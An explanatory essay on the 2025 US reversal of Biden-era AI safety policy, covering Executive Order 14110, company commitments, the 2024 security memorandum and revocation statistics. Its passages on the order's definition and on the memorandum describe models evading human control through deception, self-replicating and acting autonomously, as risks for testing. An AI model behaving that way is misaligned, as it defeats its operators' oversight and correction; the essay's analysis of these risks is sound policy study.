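# The 2025 US turn from AI safety to AI dominance, and what it shows about earlier official warnings

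## What the Biden administration said and ordered about AI risk

In the first half of 2025 the United States government changed its official position on artificial intelligence (AI). Under President Joe Biden, the White House had treated AI as a source of great benefit and serious danger, and had ordered federal agencies to prepare for the danger. President Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's main order on AI the same day. Six months later his administration published a plan for American dominance in AI, and in 2026 it brought back a voluntary form of government testing for the most capable AI systems. The speed of the 2025 change raises the question of how much officials had believed the earlier warnings and been committed to acting on them, and how much of the substance of those warnings survived.

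Much of the Biden administration's risk language, meaning its official statements about the dangers of AI, is in four documents: a set of company promises from July 2023, an executive order of 30 October 2023, a speech Vice President Kamala Harris gave two days later, and a national security memorandum from October 2024. A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it.

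### How an executive order works

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the departments and agencies of the executive branch. It relies on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing statutes, and Congress does not vote on it. Agencies carry it out as far as the law and their budgets allow. The next president can withdraw it with a signature, without a vote or a waiting period. A single item in Executive Order 14148, section 2(ggg), revoked Biden's order, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code.

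A regulation issued under an executive order is harder to remove than the order itself, because the agency normally has to go through rulemaking again to withdraw it. Only Congress can repeal a statute. The White House promised in July 2023 to pursue bipartisan legislation, and Harris repeated the promise that November, but Congress had passed no general law on AI safety by the time Biden left office. Most federal policy on frontier models therefore depended on Biden's executive actions.

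### The Biden order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is 36 pages long and consists mostly of tasks with deadlines for named officials.

Its central term is "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data so that it can serve many purposes, and "dual-use" is an older label for technology with both civilian and military applications. To meet the definition a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The drafters gave three examples of such tasks:

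- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation

A model met the definition even if it had safeguards. A chatbot that refused to help with a weapon still counted if it had the underlying ability, since someone might remove the safeguards.

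The item on evading control put something close to loss of control into an official definition, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Its wording is slightly ambiguous, because it could describe a model that deceives its own operators or one that helps a person escape oversight. The reporting rules make it more likely that the drafters were thinking at least partly of the first case, because those rules separately mention that a model might copy or spread itself.

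Those rules are in section 4.2, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to do so. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Companies had to report their training activities and how they protected them, who held the model's weights (the parameters, which amount to the finished product) and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests. These tests are structured attempts to find flaws in a system, often by people playing the attacker. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to hand over the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the influencing of real or virtual events,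 and self-replication.

Officials can't measure a model's dangerous abilities before it is trained, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and sufficiently fast network links between its machines. This helped the government identify places where someone could train a covered model within weeks. A cluster of exactly that size would need 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice.

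Much of the order dealt with subjects other than frontier models, including bias, labor and privacy. Biden told the Attorney General to report within a year on AI in sentencing, parole and policing, and told the Secretary of Labor to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. He asked his economic advisers for a report on AI's effects on the labor market and the Labor Department for best practices for employers. He also had the White House budget office examine the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers. Most of these instructions produced reports, reviews and guidance, and they had less legal force for private companies than section 4.2.

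### What was compulsory and what was voluntary

This system was partly mandatory and partly voluntary. Reporting was compulsory, since the Federal Register text uses the words "shall require" and cites a statute that gives the requirement force. But the order did not require a license, gave no official the power to approve or block a release, and did not plainly oblige companies to run tests. The interim rule covered red-team testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had tested nothing had no results to submit. The wording of the rule that would have replaced it, once NIST's guidance existed, comes closer to implying that tests take place, but it too is a requirement to hand over results.

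The July 2023 commitments were voluntary. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, lists the companies in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises, including internal and external red-teaming, protection of unreleased model weights, tools for recognising AI-generated audio and images, and public reports on what new models can and cannot do. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading systems that summer, were not covered. The White House described the promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

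Harris used similar terms in London on 1 November 2023. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that some technology companies will choose profit over the public's safety if no strong regulator oversees them. She said developers "will be required" to submit their test results, which matches the order. She also announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the next administration would rename. This new body in the Commerce Department would write standards for testing models.

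A year later, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) clarified what AISI could do. A national security memorandum is a presidential directive much like an executive order, addressed mainly to defense, intelligence and foreign affairs agencies. In this one, Biden made AISI the main contact between the government and AI developers for pre-release testing, in which the government evaluates a model, or has others evaluate it, before the developer releases it. He told the institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation". The memorandum repeatedly describes this testing as voluntary.

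The binding obligations that the White House promised in July 2023 went no further than a duty to report. Government testing before release, which both critics and supporters might see as central to a safety policy, never became compulsory under Biden. Any comparison of his policy with the voluntary scheme of 2026 needs to account for this.

Timing weakened the memorandum further. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, 88 days before his term ended. The 180-day deadline for the first tests fell in late April 2025, and AISI's first annual report to the president was due in July 2025. The drafters knew that a different president would receive it, but not who, because the election was still twelve days away.

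### Where loss of control appears

The July 2023 commitments include loss of control in a list of things to test for. The companies promised to give significant attention to the capacity of models to "self-replicate" and to the effects of connecting models to tools, including physical systems. The Biden order contains little about loss of control beyond the clause about evading human control and the line about self-replication. Section 4 has whole subsections on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, on chemical and biological threats, and on AI-generated images and sound, but none on loss of control.

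Harris left it out altogether. In a speech the day before she joined an international summit on AI safety, she did use the word "existential", which in this field usually refers to threats to humanity's survival. But her examples were AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, both of which need a human attacker. She argued that the threat is also existential for a man who loses his health coverage to a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation. She said AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

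Harris may have been arguing that present harms deserve the same urgency as future ones, a substantive view with many defenders. Or her broader use of "safety" may have stretched the word until it no longer meant anything specific, making it easier for opponents to dismiss as one party's social program. The speech alone does not show which reading is right, but it does show that the administration's public case for AI safety on an international stage did not rest on the risk of machines escaping human control.

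The memorandum is more technically detailed. Its list of risks for AISI to assess includes "system autonomy", along with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The tests were to check whether a model could carry out malicious behavior autonomously, and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The memorandum also defines two terms that later officials used rather loosely. "AI safety" means reducing harm from malicious use, misapplication, accidents and unintended model behavior, and "AI security" means protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage. Under these definitions, loss of control is a safety problem, since a model can behave in ways nobody intended even when its weights are well guarded.

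### American leadership and rival powers

Competition was part of this record from the beginning. In July 2023 the White House wanted legislation that would "help America lead the way in responsible innovation and protection". Biden wrote in his order that the pace of AI progress compelled the United States to lead, for the sake of its security, economy and society. He eased visa rules to draw foreign AI talent, and he told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. But the order's leadership passages name no rival country, and they define leadership partly as building safeguards and promoting them to other countries, "including our competitors". Harris mentioned no rival either, though the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) on her London announcements presented them as evidence of American leadership on AI.

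The White House took a harder tone in its October 2024 memorandum. It warned that without quick action the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors", that those competitors were working hard to catch up, and that foreign states almost certainly aimed to obtain American AI advances for their own ends. Castro (2024), writing for a technology policy think tank in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, saw the memorandum as proof that the administration took the danger of losing a global AI race seriously. That is a fair reading, although the memorandum also contains the testing program and long passages on civil rights.

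The limits on exporting advanced chips to China also predated the Biden order by a year. The administration imposed them in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described their history in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI, and they spent that year and the next preparing the limits. In public they justified the limits by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and Buchanan maintains that this justification was entirely true.

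Two days before Biden left office, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that every background conversation with his top officials came back to China. The officials did have concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but according to the column, in private they judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. Their message was roughly that "nothing else matters." This is the journalists' paraphrase of unnamed sources, who may well have stressed the rivalry because they were discussing it with reporters. Still, it is the most awkward evidence about motive, because it directly reports that these officials' private priorities were narrower than their public ones.

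### The kinds of risk on the record

Six kinds of risk recur across the four documents. Comparing later policies with this list shows whether they stopped addressing all six risks or only some, for example discrimination but not biological weapons.

| Risk | Company commitments, July 2023 | Biden order, October 2023 | Harris speech, November 2023 | Memorandum, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
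| Discrimination | Research on avoiding bias | A full section, on courts, benefits, hiring and housing | Biased facial recognition | Among the risks that agencies must manage in their own use |
| Disinformation | Marking of AI-generated audio and images only | Named in the opening; guidance on labeling | A threat to democracy | Research on detecting misleading media |
| Jobs | Training for workers, no mention of job loss | A full section | Workers' rights only, in passing | Not named as a risk |
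| Cyberattack | Red-team testing | In the model definition | "Existential" | Voluntary and classified tests |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Red-team testing | In the model definition; a subsection of its own | "Existential" (bioweapons only) | Voluntary and classified tests |
| Loss of control | Self-replication | Evasion of human control; self-replication | Absent | "System autonomy" |

Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the only risks that all four documents treat as grave. Only one document gives jobs a firm place. The table leaves out privacy, which the order covers at length, because it concerns how people and agencies handle data more than what AI systems might do.

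### What the officials said after leaving office

Two of the people who shaped the Biden administration's AI policy kept using risk language after they left those jobs, which suggests they hadn't used it only because the work called for it.

Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser for the whole term. In his last days in office he told Axios that he was "not an AI doomer" but that the country had to be honest about the downside risks and manage them (reproduced in Slashdot's *In AI Arms Race, America Needs Private Companies, Warns National Security Advisor*, 2025). In an August 2025 podcast, he grouped AI's risks and opportunities as security, economic, social or existential (republished in 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin’s AI Policy approach*). He wanted the United States and China to "compete like hell" with guardrails against conflict. In *China and America must get serious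 about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argued that neither country should race ahead without talking to the other about the grave risks. A month later he warned that China might overtake the United States (CNN, 2026). At Harvard in October 2026 he estimated the American lead at about six months and cautioned that the effort to keep it should not come at the expense of safety (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026).

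In early 2025, Buchanan spoke to the journalist Ezra Klein about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In that interview, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he said the Biden team had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after they left and that their successors would have to deal with. Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, reported that Buchanan expected transformative AI before the end of the decade and was trying to persuade anyone who would listen to take the possibility seriously.

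Statements like these are easy to make, and both men have a record to defend. Buchanan's account of hiring is somewhat stronger evidence, because hiring takes money and effort. He told ChinaTalk that the administration had probably brought in more than a thousand people during 2023 and 2024 to give agencies the capacity to handle AI. But the figure is his own estimate, and the new staff were there for AI policy in general, which included getting agencies to use the technology. In the same interview he called preeminence in AI "a very important goal".

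On balance, these statements make it hard to believe that Sullivan and Buchanan were pretending. They continued to stress both the dangers of AI and the rivalry with China, as the memorandum does, when their jobs no longer required it. The statements are much weaker evidence of which concern would have taken priority if the two had conflicted, and the Axios report suggests it would have been China. Both men also came to AI through national security, so their sincerity is little evidence that the officials who wrote the sections on bias and workers were sincere.

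### The events of 2025

- **20 January:** Trump takes office and revokes the Biden order.
- **23 January:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which, in the text that the Federal Register (2025) printed, orders a review of all actions under the Biden order and calls for a new action plan.
- **11 February:** Vice President JD Vance tells a summit in Paris that he has not come to talk about AI safety.
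- **3 June:** The Commerce Department renames AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **1 July:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **23 July:** The White House publishes "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan".

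## Three readings of the reversal and how to tell them apart

Three readings fit the events of 2025. On the shallow reading, officials had little belief in the earlier risk language or commitment to it, so it was easy to drop. On the partisan reading, the language expressed one party's position and was dropped when that party lost office. On the preservation reading, part of the substance survived under other words, mainly "security". The return of voluntary pre-release testing in 2026 suggests a fourth, the relearning reading, on which new AI capabilities led Trump's officials to the concern independently of Biden's.

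### The case for each reading

The shallow reading has few open defenders, but some of the evidence for it predates the 2024 election. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk about their technology, finds an early sign of the change at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen AI companies made safety commitments but innovation was also on the agenda. Biden was still president, so a change of party can't explain it. Defenders of the shallow reading could add that his administration never made testing compulsory, and that his officials reportedly cared most about China in private. But officials can want innovation and still believe AI is dangerous, and the October 2024 memorandum covered loss of control in more technical detail than the Biden order had. The study also calls Trump's election "a pivotal moment".

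The partisan reading doesn't require anyone to have been insincere. Democrats may have believed their own warnings, while Republicans came to hear "AI safety" as the name of a Democratic program that also covered bias and misinformation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports one observer's view that the term had been "poisoned", though it adds that the new conservative policy was not necessarily against all guardrails. The labels still mattered in June 2026, when Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government access to some models before their release. According to Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), the administration took pains to distinguish the order from Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The Week's *AI*, a digest of press comment from that spring, cites a joint article by Ben Buchanan and Dean Ball, a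 former AI adviser in Trump's White House, who argued that AI safety shouldn't be a partisan issue, which suggests that it was becoming one.

In an opinion piece the day after the Commerce Department renamed AISI, Paulo Carvao (2025) came close to the preservation reading, writing that the announcement confirmed the new administration's commitment to AI standards while moving the emphasis from safety to secure innovation. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on how organizations keep track of their AI systems, describes a split by type of risk, in which federal policy gave less priority to safety and bias and more to AI cybersecurity. Britain similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute but, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out, left the institute's fundamental objectives unchanged.

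Some policies that appear to have survived the reversal prove little. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations, stayed in effect after January 2025, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that NIST had published it before the Biden order and that its status never depended on the order. The framework didn't go unnoticed either, since the July 2025 Action Plan called for removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Race Isn't Real*.

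Several journalists offered versions of the relearning explanation in 2026. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with superior hacking abilities, had "spooked the national security apparatus". Mike Masnick of Techdirt thought that Trump tends to call things stupid and later discover that they were necessary. If they are right, testing in 2024 and 2026 looks alike because the same problem led two administrations to a similar answer. But new capabilities may be only part of the cause. Nguyen also noted that foreign governments had begun writing their own AI rules, and that the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had argued the industry's case as Trump's AI adviser, had lost that post in March. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) rejects descriptions of the June 2026 order as either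 a quiet borrowing from Biden or a reversal of Trump's deregulation.

### Belief, commitment and durability

Arguments about the reversal often treat three questions as one: whether the speakers believed what they said, whether the state had committed to it by taking on burdens or obligations, and whether anyone had built the policy to outlast the people who made it. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage touches on the difference when he says that outsiders may doubt both whether claims about AI are true and whether they will stay true.

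A successor's reversal is direct evidence about commitment and durability, because a policy that a president can end with a signature has little protecting it. The reversal is only weak evidence about what Biden's officials believed, since Trump's decision to revoke the Biden order reflected Trump's views. It would suggest they were insincere mainly if they could have made the policy harder to undo and chose not to. They had some room to do so, for example by finishing binding regulations sooner, but a statute needed Congress, and Republicans held the House from January 2023.

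Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call a closely related difficulty the "type shift problem". They ask how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Standard models of signaling assume that each state has a fixed "type", a set of hidden characteristics such as how aggressive it is. In practice, a state's type can change sharply because new people take over or the same people change their minds, so a signal that would be credible from a state with a fixed type can fail. By the same logic, a foreign government that trusted Harris in November 2023 could have judged her correctly but still been wrong about what the United States would later do.

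### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or act that would require a large sacrifice from someone who didn't mean it. Suppose any government gains *b* in public credit from an act that looks like concern about AI, a government that really wants the danger reduced gains a further *v*, and either kind gives up *k* by acting. An insincere government will act only if *k* is less than *b*, while a sincere one will act whenever *k* is less than *b* + *v*. So the act separates the two only when *b* < *k* < *b* + *v*. A speech requires almost no sacrifice, so both kinds of government would give one.

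In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) describes two ways for leaders to take on such costs. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer later if they don't follow through, usually from voters who object to a broken promise. Or they can sink costs by taking them on at the start, as when a government mobilizes troops. In his mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admits that real leaders don't always behave this way and treats the gap as a puzzle. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits him with separating commitment from signaling, which scholars of international relations had often confused.

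A brief on AI from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, adds two more kinds. Installment costs are those a government continues to bear in the future, such as ongoing verification, and reducible costs are those it bears up front but can offset later. The brief classes public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, and licensing rules and investment in test facilities as sunk costs.

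Public promises that tie one president's hands are a poor guarantee of what a president from another party will do. Biden would have suffered politically for abandoning his own promises, but Trump's voters had no reason to punish him for abandoning Biden's. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders even for breaking promises to foreign adversaries. Biden's public commitments could therefore be decent evidence of his intentions without binding the next president.

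The table ranks the main Biden-era acts roughly by how much sacrifice they required, from least to most. The ranking is a judgment, since nobody has measured these sacrifices on one scale.

| Act | Cost to the Biden administration | Value as evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| Harris's London speech, November 2023 | Almost nothing at the time; embarrassment if Biden had not followed it up | Low |
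| Company commitments, July 2023 | Little, since the companies did most of the work | Low |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Staff time; the testing was voluntary and the term was nearly over | Low to moderate |
| Reports and guidance under the Biden order | Staff time in many agencies | Moderate |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Continuing compliance work | Moderate |
| AISI and the hiring of AI staff | Salaries and testing capacity | Moderate to high |
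| Compulsory reporting by developers | Opposition from industry and possible lawsuits | High |

The memorandum ranks low partly because it wasn't an independent decision. Its opening states that it fulfills an instruction in the Biden order. CNAS (2024), a defense think tank, published that opening with comments.

A White House budget office memo, M-24-10, set the rules for agencies. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI conditions in federal grants, reports that the memo did not cover grant programs, while a parallel biosecurity policy put risk controls on grant money. So the administration used a stronger instrument against biological risk than for AI in general.

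There was little new money. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, the order gave no funding to a planned national research resource for AI, although the task force behind the plan had recommended asking Congress for it. This is weak evidence of indifference, because only Congress can appropriate money. The most expensive measure was arguably the limit on chip exports, which cost American companies sales, but it is better evidence of concern about China than about AI safety.

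### How often presidents revoke earlier orders

Presidents routinely revoke executive orders they inherit. The main statistical study of this is *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), by the political scientist Sharece Thrower. She studied how long orders last using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Her data covered revocations between 1937 and 2013. She found evidence that an order's lifespan depends both on features fixed when the president signs it and on political conditions that change afterwards.

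Lowande and Poznansky rechecked that work in *Executive Action that Lasts*. They found that Thrower's data credited 65 revocations to the wrong president. They also found that a single 1986 order by Ronald Reagan, which mostly revoked orders that were already obsolete, accounted for about 23 percent of all revocations. Correcting the errors left the results broadly similar, but many of the estimated effects shrank, disappeared or changed direction depending on which other variables the model included. The most robust finding was that disagreement between the old president and the new one makes revocation more likely.

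Their own model covers 6,373 orders and allows a rough estimate for a case like Biden's, in which a president signs an easily reversible order under divided government and the next president's party also controls Congress. Their coefficients imply that a change of party multiplies the odds of revocation during the next term by about 3.8 with control variables and about 1.6 without them. If an order had a 10 percent chance of revocation under a successor of the same party, its chance under a successor of the other party would be about 30 percent with the controls and 15 percent without them.

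*Between Two Fires*, a follow-up to Thrower's study, covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them, or 32.9 percent, but the average chance of revocation in any given year was only 1.1 percent. Orders far from the sitting president's ideology were more likely to be revoked, and the odds of revocation were 86 percent lower under divided government. In January 2025, Trump inherited an order from a president of the other party, and his own party controlled Congress.

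A simpler count points the other way. In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee examined 4,244 orders from Harry Truman to Barack Obama and found that later presidents had reversed only 508, about 12 percent. Only 5 percent of those reversals came in a president's first 30 days. The average number of reversals per year was nearly the same after a change of party (7.8) as without one (7.1). Pfiffner and Lee suggest that this is because most orders are routine, and that the few that set policy keep changing. Jimmy Carter loosened the rules on government secrecy, Reagan tightened them, and Bill Clinton loosened them again. Those later changes give little reason to think Carter didn't care about openness.

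Trump's reversals in 2025 were extreme by recent standards. *Between Two Fires* reports that, in their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama nine of Bush's and Trump eleven of Obama's. A Vanderbilt University study (2019) described Trump's 2017 reversals as relatively modest. *Swept Away* (Rudalevige, 2026) reports that he rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on his first day in 2025. The Washington Times (2026) counted 104 of Biden's 162 orders revoked within a year, or about 64 percent, though the true share may be a little lower if the 104 include memoranda. Trump also revoked Executive Order 11246, which barred discrimination by federal contractors. According to Brookings' *An executive order explainer*, it had stayed in force under every earlier president, including Trump in his first term.

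The new White House was therefore likely to revoke Biden's AI order whatever anyone there thought about AI. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a mathematical study of why some presidential actions outlast hostile successors, attributes their survival to the power of interest groups, which a sympathetic president's action can strengthen. The Biden order lacked this common source of protection, since it required paperwork from a few large developers and gave few organized groups much to lose from its repeal.

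### What revocation alone can show

An illustrative calculation makes the point more precise. The numbers are invented. Suppose that, before learning of the revocation, someone thinks the shallow, partisan and preservation readings equally likely, at one third each. Suppose also that revocation on the first day had these chances:

- 90 percent if the shallow reading is true, because nothing much protected the order
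- 95 percent if the partisan reading is true, because the order carried the other party's name
- 80 percent if the preservation reading is true, because a president who wanted some of the content might have amended the order, but could also revoke it and bring parts back under a new title

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies each reading's starting probability by the chance of the evidence under that reading, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. All three readings started at 33 percent, so the starting probabilities cancel out and each chance is simply divided by the sum of the three, 2.65. The shallow reading ends at 0.90/2.65, or about 34 percent, the partisan reading at 36 percent and the preservation reading at 30 percent. These are all close to 33 percent, so the revocation does very little to show which reading is right.

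Other evidence could change the probabilities much more. Suppose the government's testing team kept its staff and its work, and that this was 80 percent likely under the preservation reading but only 20 percent likely under each of the others. The probability of the preservation reading would then rise from 30 percent to about 63 percent. These numbers are invented too, but they show why it helps to look for facts that would be likely under one reading and unlikely under the others.

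More than one of the readings can be true, although the example treats them as rivals. Biden's officials might have cared deeply about biological weapons and used the word "existential" loosely. Republicans might have dropped the work on bias for partisan reasons and kept the work on cyberattacks because they shared the concern. So it makes more sense to test the readings separately for each kind of risk than to look for one that explains everything.

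### What each reading predicts

The predictions below are for the pure form of each reading.

| Evidence | Shallow | Partisan | Preservation | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Warnings fade in both parties, starting before the election | Republicans drop the Democrats' terms; Democrats keep them | New terms for the same dangers appear early in 2025 | Warnings are rare until new models appear, then return |
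| Staff | Few specialists, and no effort to keep them | Biden-era teams leave or lose their role | Technical staff stay and carry on testing | Expertise runs down, then officials rebuild it |
| Budgets | Little money under either president | Funding falls with the change of party | Funding continues under a new heading | Funding rises only after new capabilities appear |
| Risk types | All six fade | Everything tied to Biden's "AI safety" falls, even work on weapons | Cyberattacks and weapons survive; bias and disinformation may not | The risks that new models have demonstrated return first |
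| Party votes | Neither party spends much effort on the issue | Votes split along party lines | Both parties support measures presented as security | Republican votes shift after new capabilities appear |

Preservation and relearning are the hardest to tell apart, because both end with the government testing models for dangerous abilities. They differ in what happened between the change of president and the arrival of models like Mythos. If officials kept testing for the same dangers throughout 2025, with the same people and methods, they preserved at least part of the earlier policy. If they stopped and had to start again, relearning is the better explanation. Both could also be true, since a testing team that survived 2025 could have shown a skeptical White House what the new models could do.

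## The revocation of Executive Order 14110

According to The Washington Times (2024), Trump told a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed the order, that he would cancel it on his first day back in office and would also ban the use of AI to censor Americans. Most of the order's deadlines had not yet passed, so he can't have based the promise on how the order had worked in practice.

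### The platform promise

The Republican Party adopted the promise in July 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. The platform text, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, calls the Biden order "dangerous" and promises to repeal it because it hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The drafters placed the promise in the economy chapter, under "Champion Innovation", as Grant noted in *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority*.

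The first reason is economic and the second is about political values. Neither is a denial that AI might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Platforms have little room for detail, so the omission proves little. But the party was attacking the order as a Democratic program, as we would expect under the partisan reading.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street, objected instead to Biden's method. He called the platform's position an unsurprising backlash against a president who had tried to make AI law "by executive decree". Someone who took the dangers seriously could share that objection.

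An AI executive order can remain in force after the presidency changes party. Trump signed Executive Order 13859 in February 2019, during his first term, and Biden did not revoke it.

### Two orders in four days

Trump kept the promise on his first day in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists 78 Biden actions for revocation, including Executive Order 14110. Of these, 67 are executive orders and 11 are memoranda. The opening section justifies the list by attacking diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism", and doesn't mention AI. Executive Order 14110 appears between an order that ended COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one that imposed sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Twelve of the 78 actions only settled who would run a department or office if its head's post fell vacant.

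The Republican platform had singled out the Biden order for repeal six months earlier, so its inclusion in the list of revoked orders was deliberate. That promise is better evidence of Republican motives than the revocation itself, because the list provides very little evidence of what the new White House thought of AI risk.

Revoking the order ended Biden's instructions to agencies but did not undo what the agencies had already done in response. Trump therefore told two of his policy councils to review all agency actions taken under the 78 revoked documents and to propose more revocations within 45 days. He revoked 19 more documents in March, according to the White House.

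Three days after the first order, he signed one about AI alone. Executive Order 14179, printed as the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The stated purposes are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The only fault in AI systems that it mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It contains three main instructions:

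- Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security were to write an action plan within 180 days.
- The same advisers were to review at once every policy, rule and other action taken under the Biden order.
- The White House budget office was to revise its two memos on agencies' use and purchase of AI within 60 days.

The review required the advisers to identify any action that was or might be inconsistent with the dominance policy, or an obstacle to it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. The test was broad, but measures that didn't get in the way of American dominance could stay. Trump didn't require the advisers to publish their findings, so it is hard to trace what they decided about each measure.

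Eric Gastfriend, who runs the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies after the first order. He called the second order "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy.

Trump's account of the revocation became harsher over time. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". He attributed the revocation to his order of 23 January, but he had revoked the Biden order three days earlier, in a batch of revocations.

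### What agencies had already finished

By January 2025 agencies had completed much of what Biden had asked for. On the order's first anniversary, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had finished every task due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all", on schedule. This is the administration's own count, published six days before the election, and it doesn't measure the quality of the work.

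Revocation affected this work unevenly. It couldn't undo finished studies, such as the Commerce Department's report on models whose weights anyone can download, or repeal regulations that rested on other laws. By July 2024, according to Defense One (2024), the order had led to a final rule applying health programs' nondiscrimination requirements to AI. That rule rested on the Affordable Care Act.

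Continuing work was much more exposed to the revocation because it depended on officials choosing to keep doing it. AISI had signed testing agreements with two leading developers and begun examining their models before release. The Energy Department was testing models for risks to nuclear security. The White House science office had written a framework asking companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Starting in 2025, agencies were to require the researchers they fund to buy only from companies that followed it.

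According to the anniversary statement, the administration's "AI Talent Surge" recruited more than 250 AI specialists, far fewer than the thousand or more that Buchanan later estimated for 2023 and 2024. The two figures may cover different kinds of staff and slightly different periods. But only the lower figure is documented, and it makes hiring a weaker sign of commitment than his estimate would.

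### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

The most important unfinished item was the reporting requirement for developers. Biden had given the Commerce Department 90 days to impose it. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning very powerful models. By October 2024, according to the White House statement, companies had reported test results, training plans and large computing clusters.

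A survey is a single request, so the department also drafted a permanent regulation, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September. It would have worked as follows:

1. Every quarter, a company would tell the department by email whether it planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster.
2. The department would send questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
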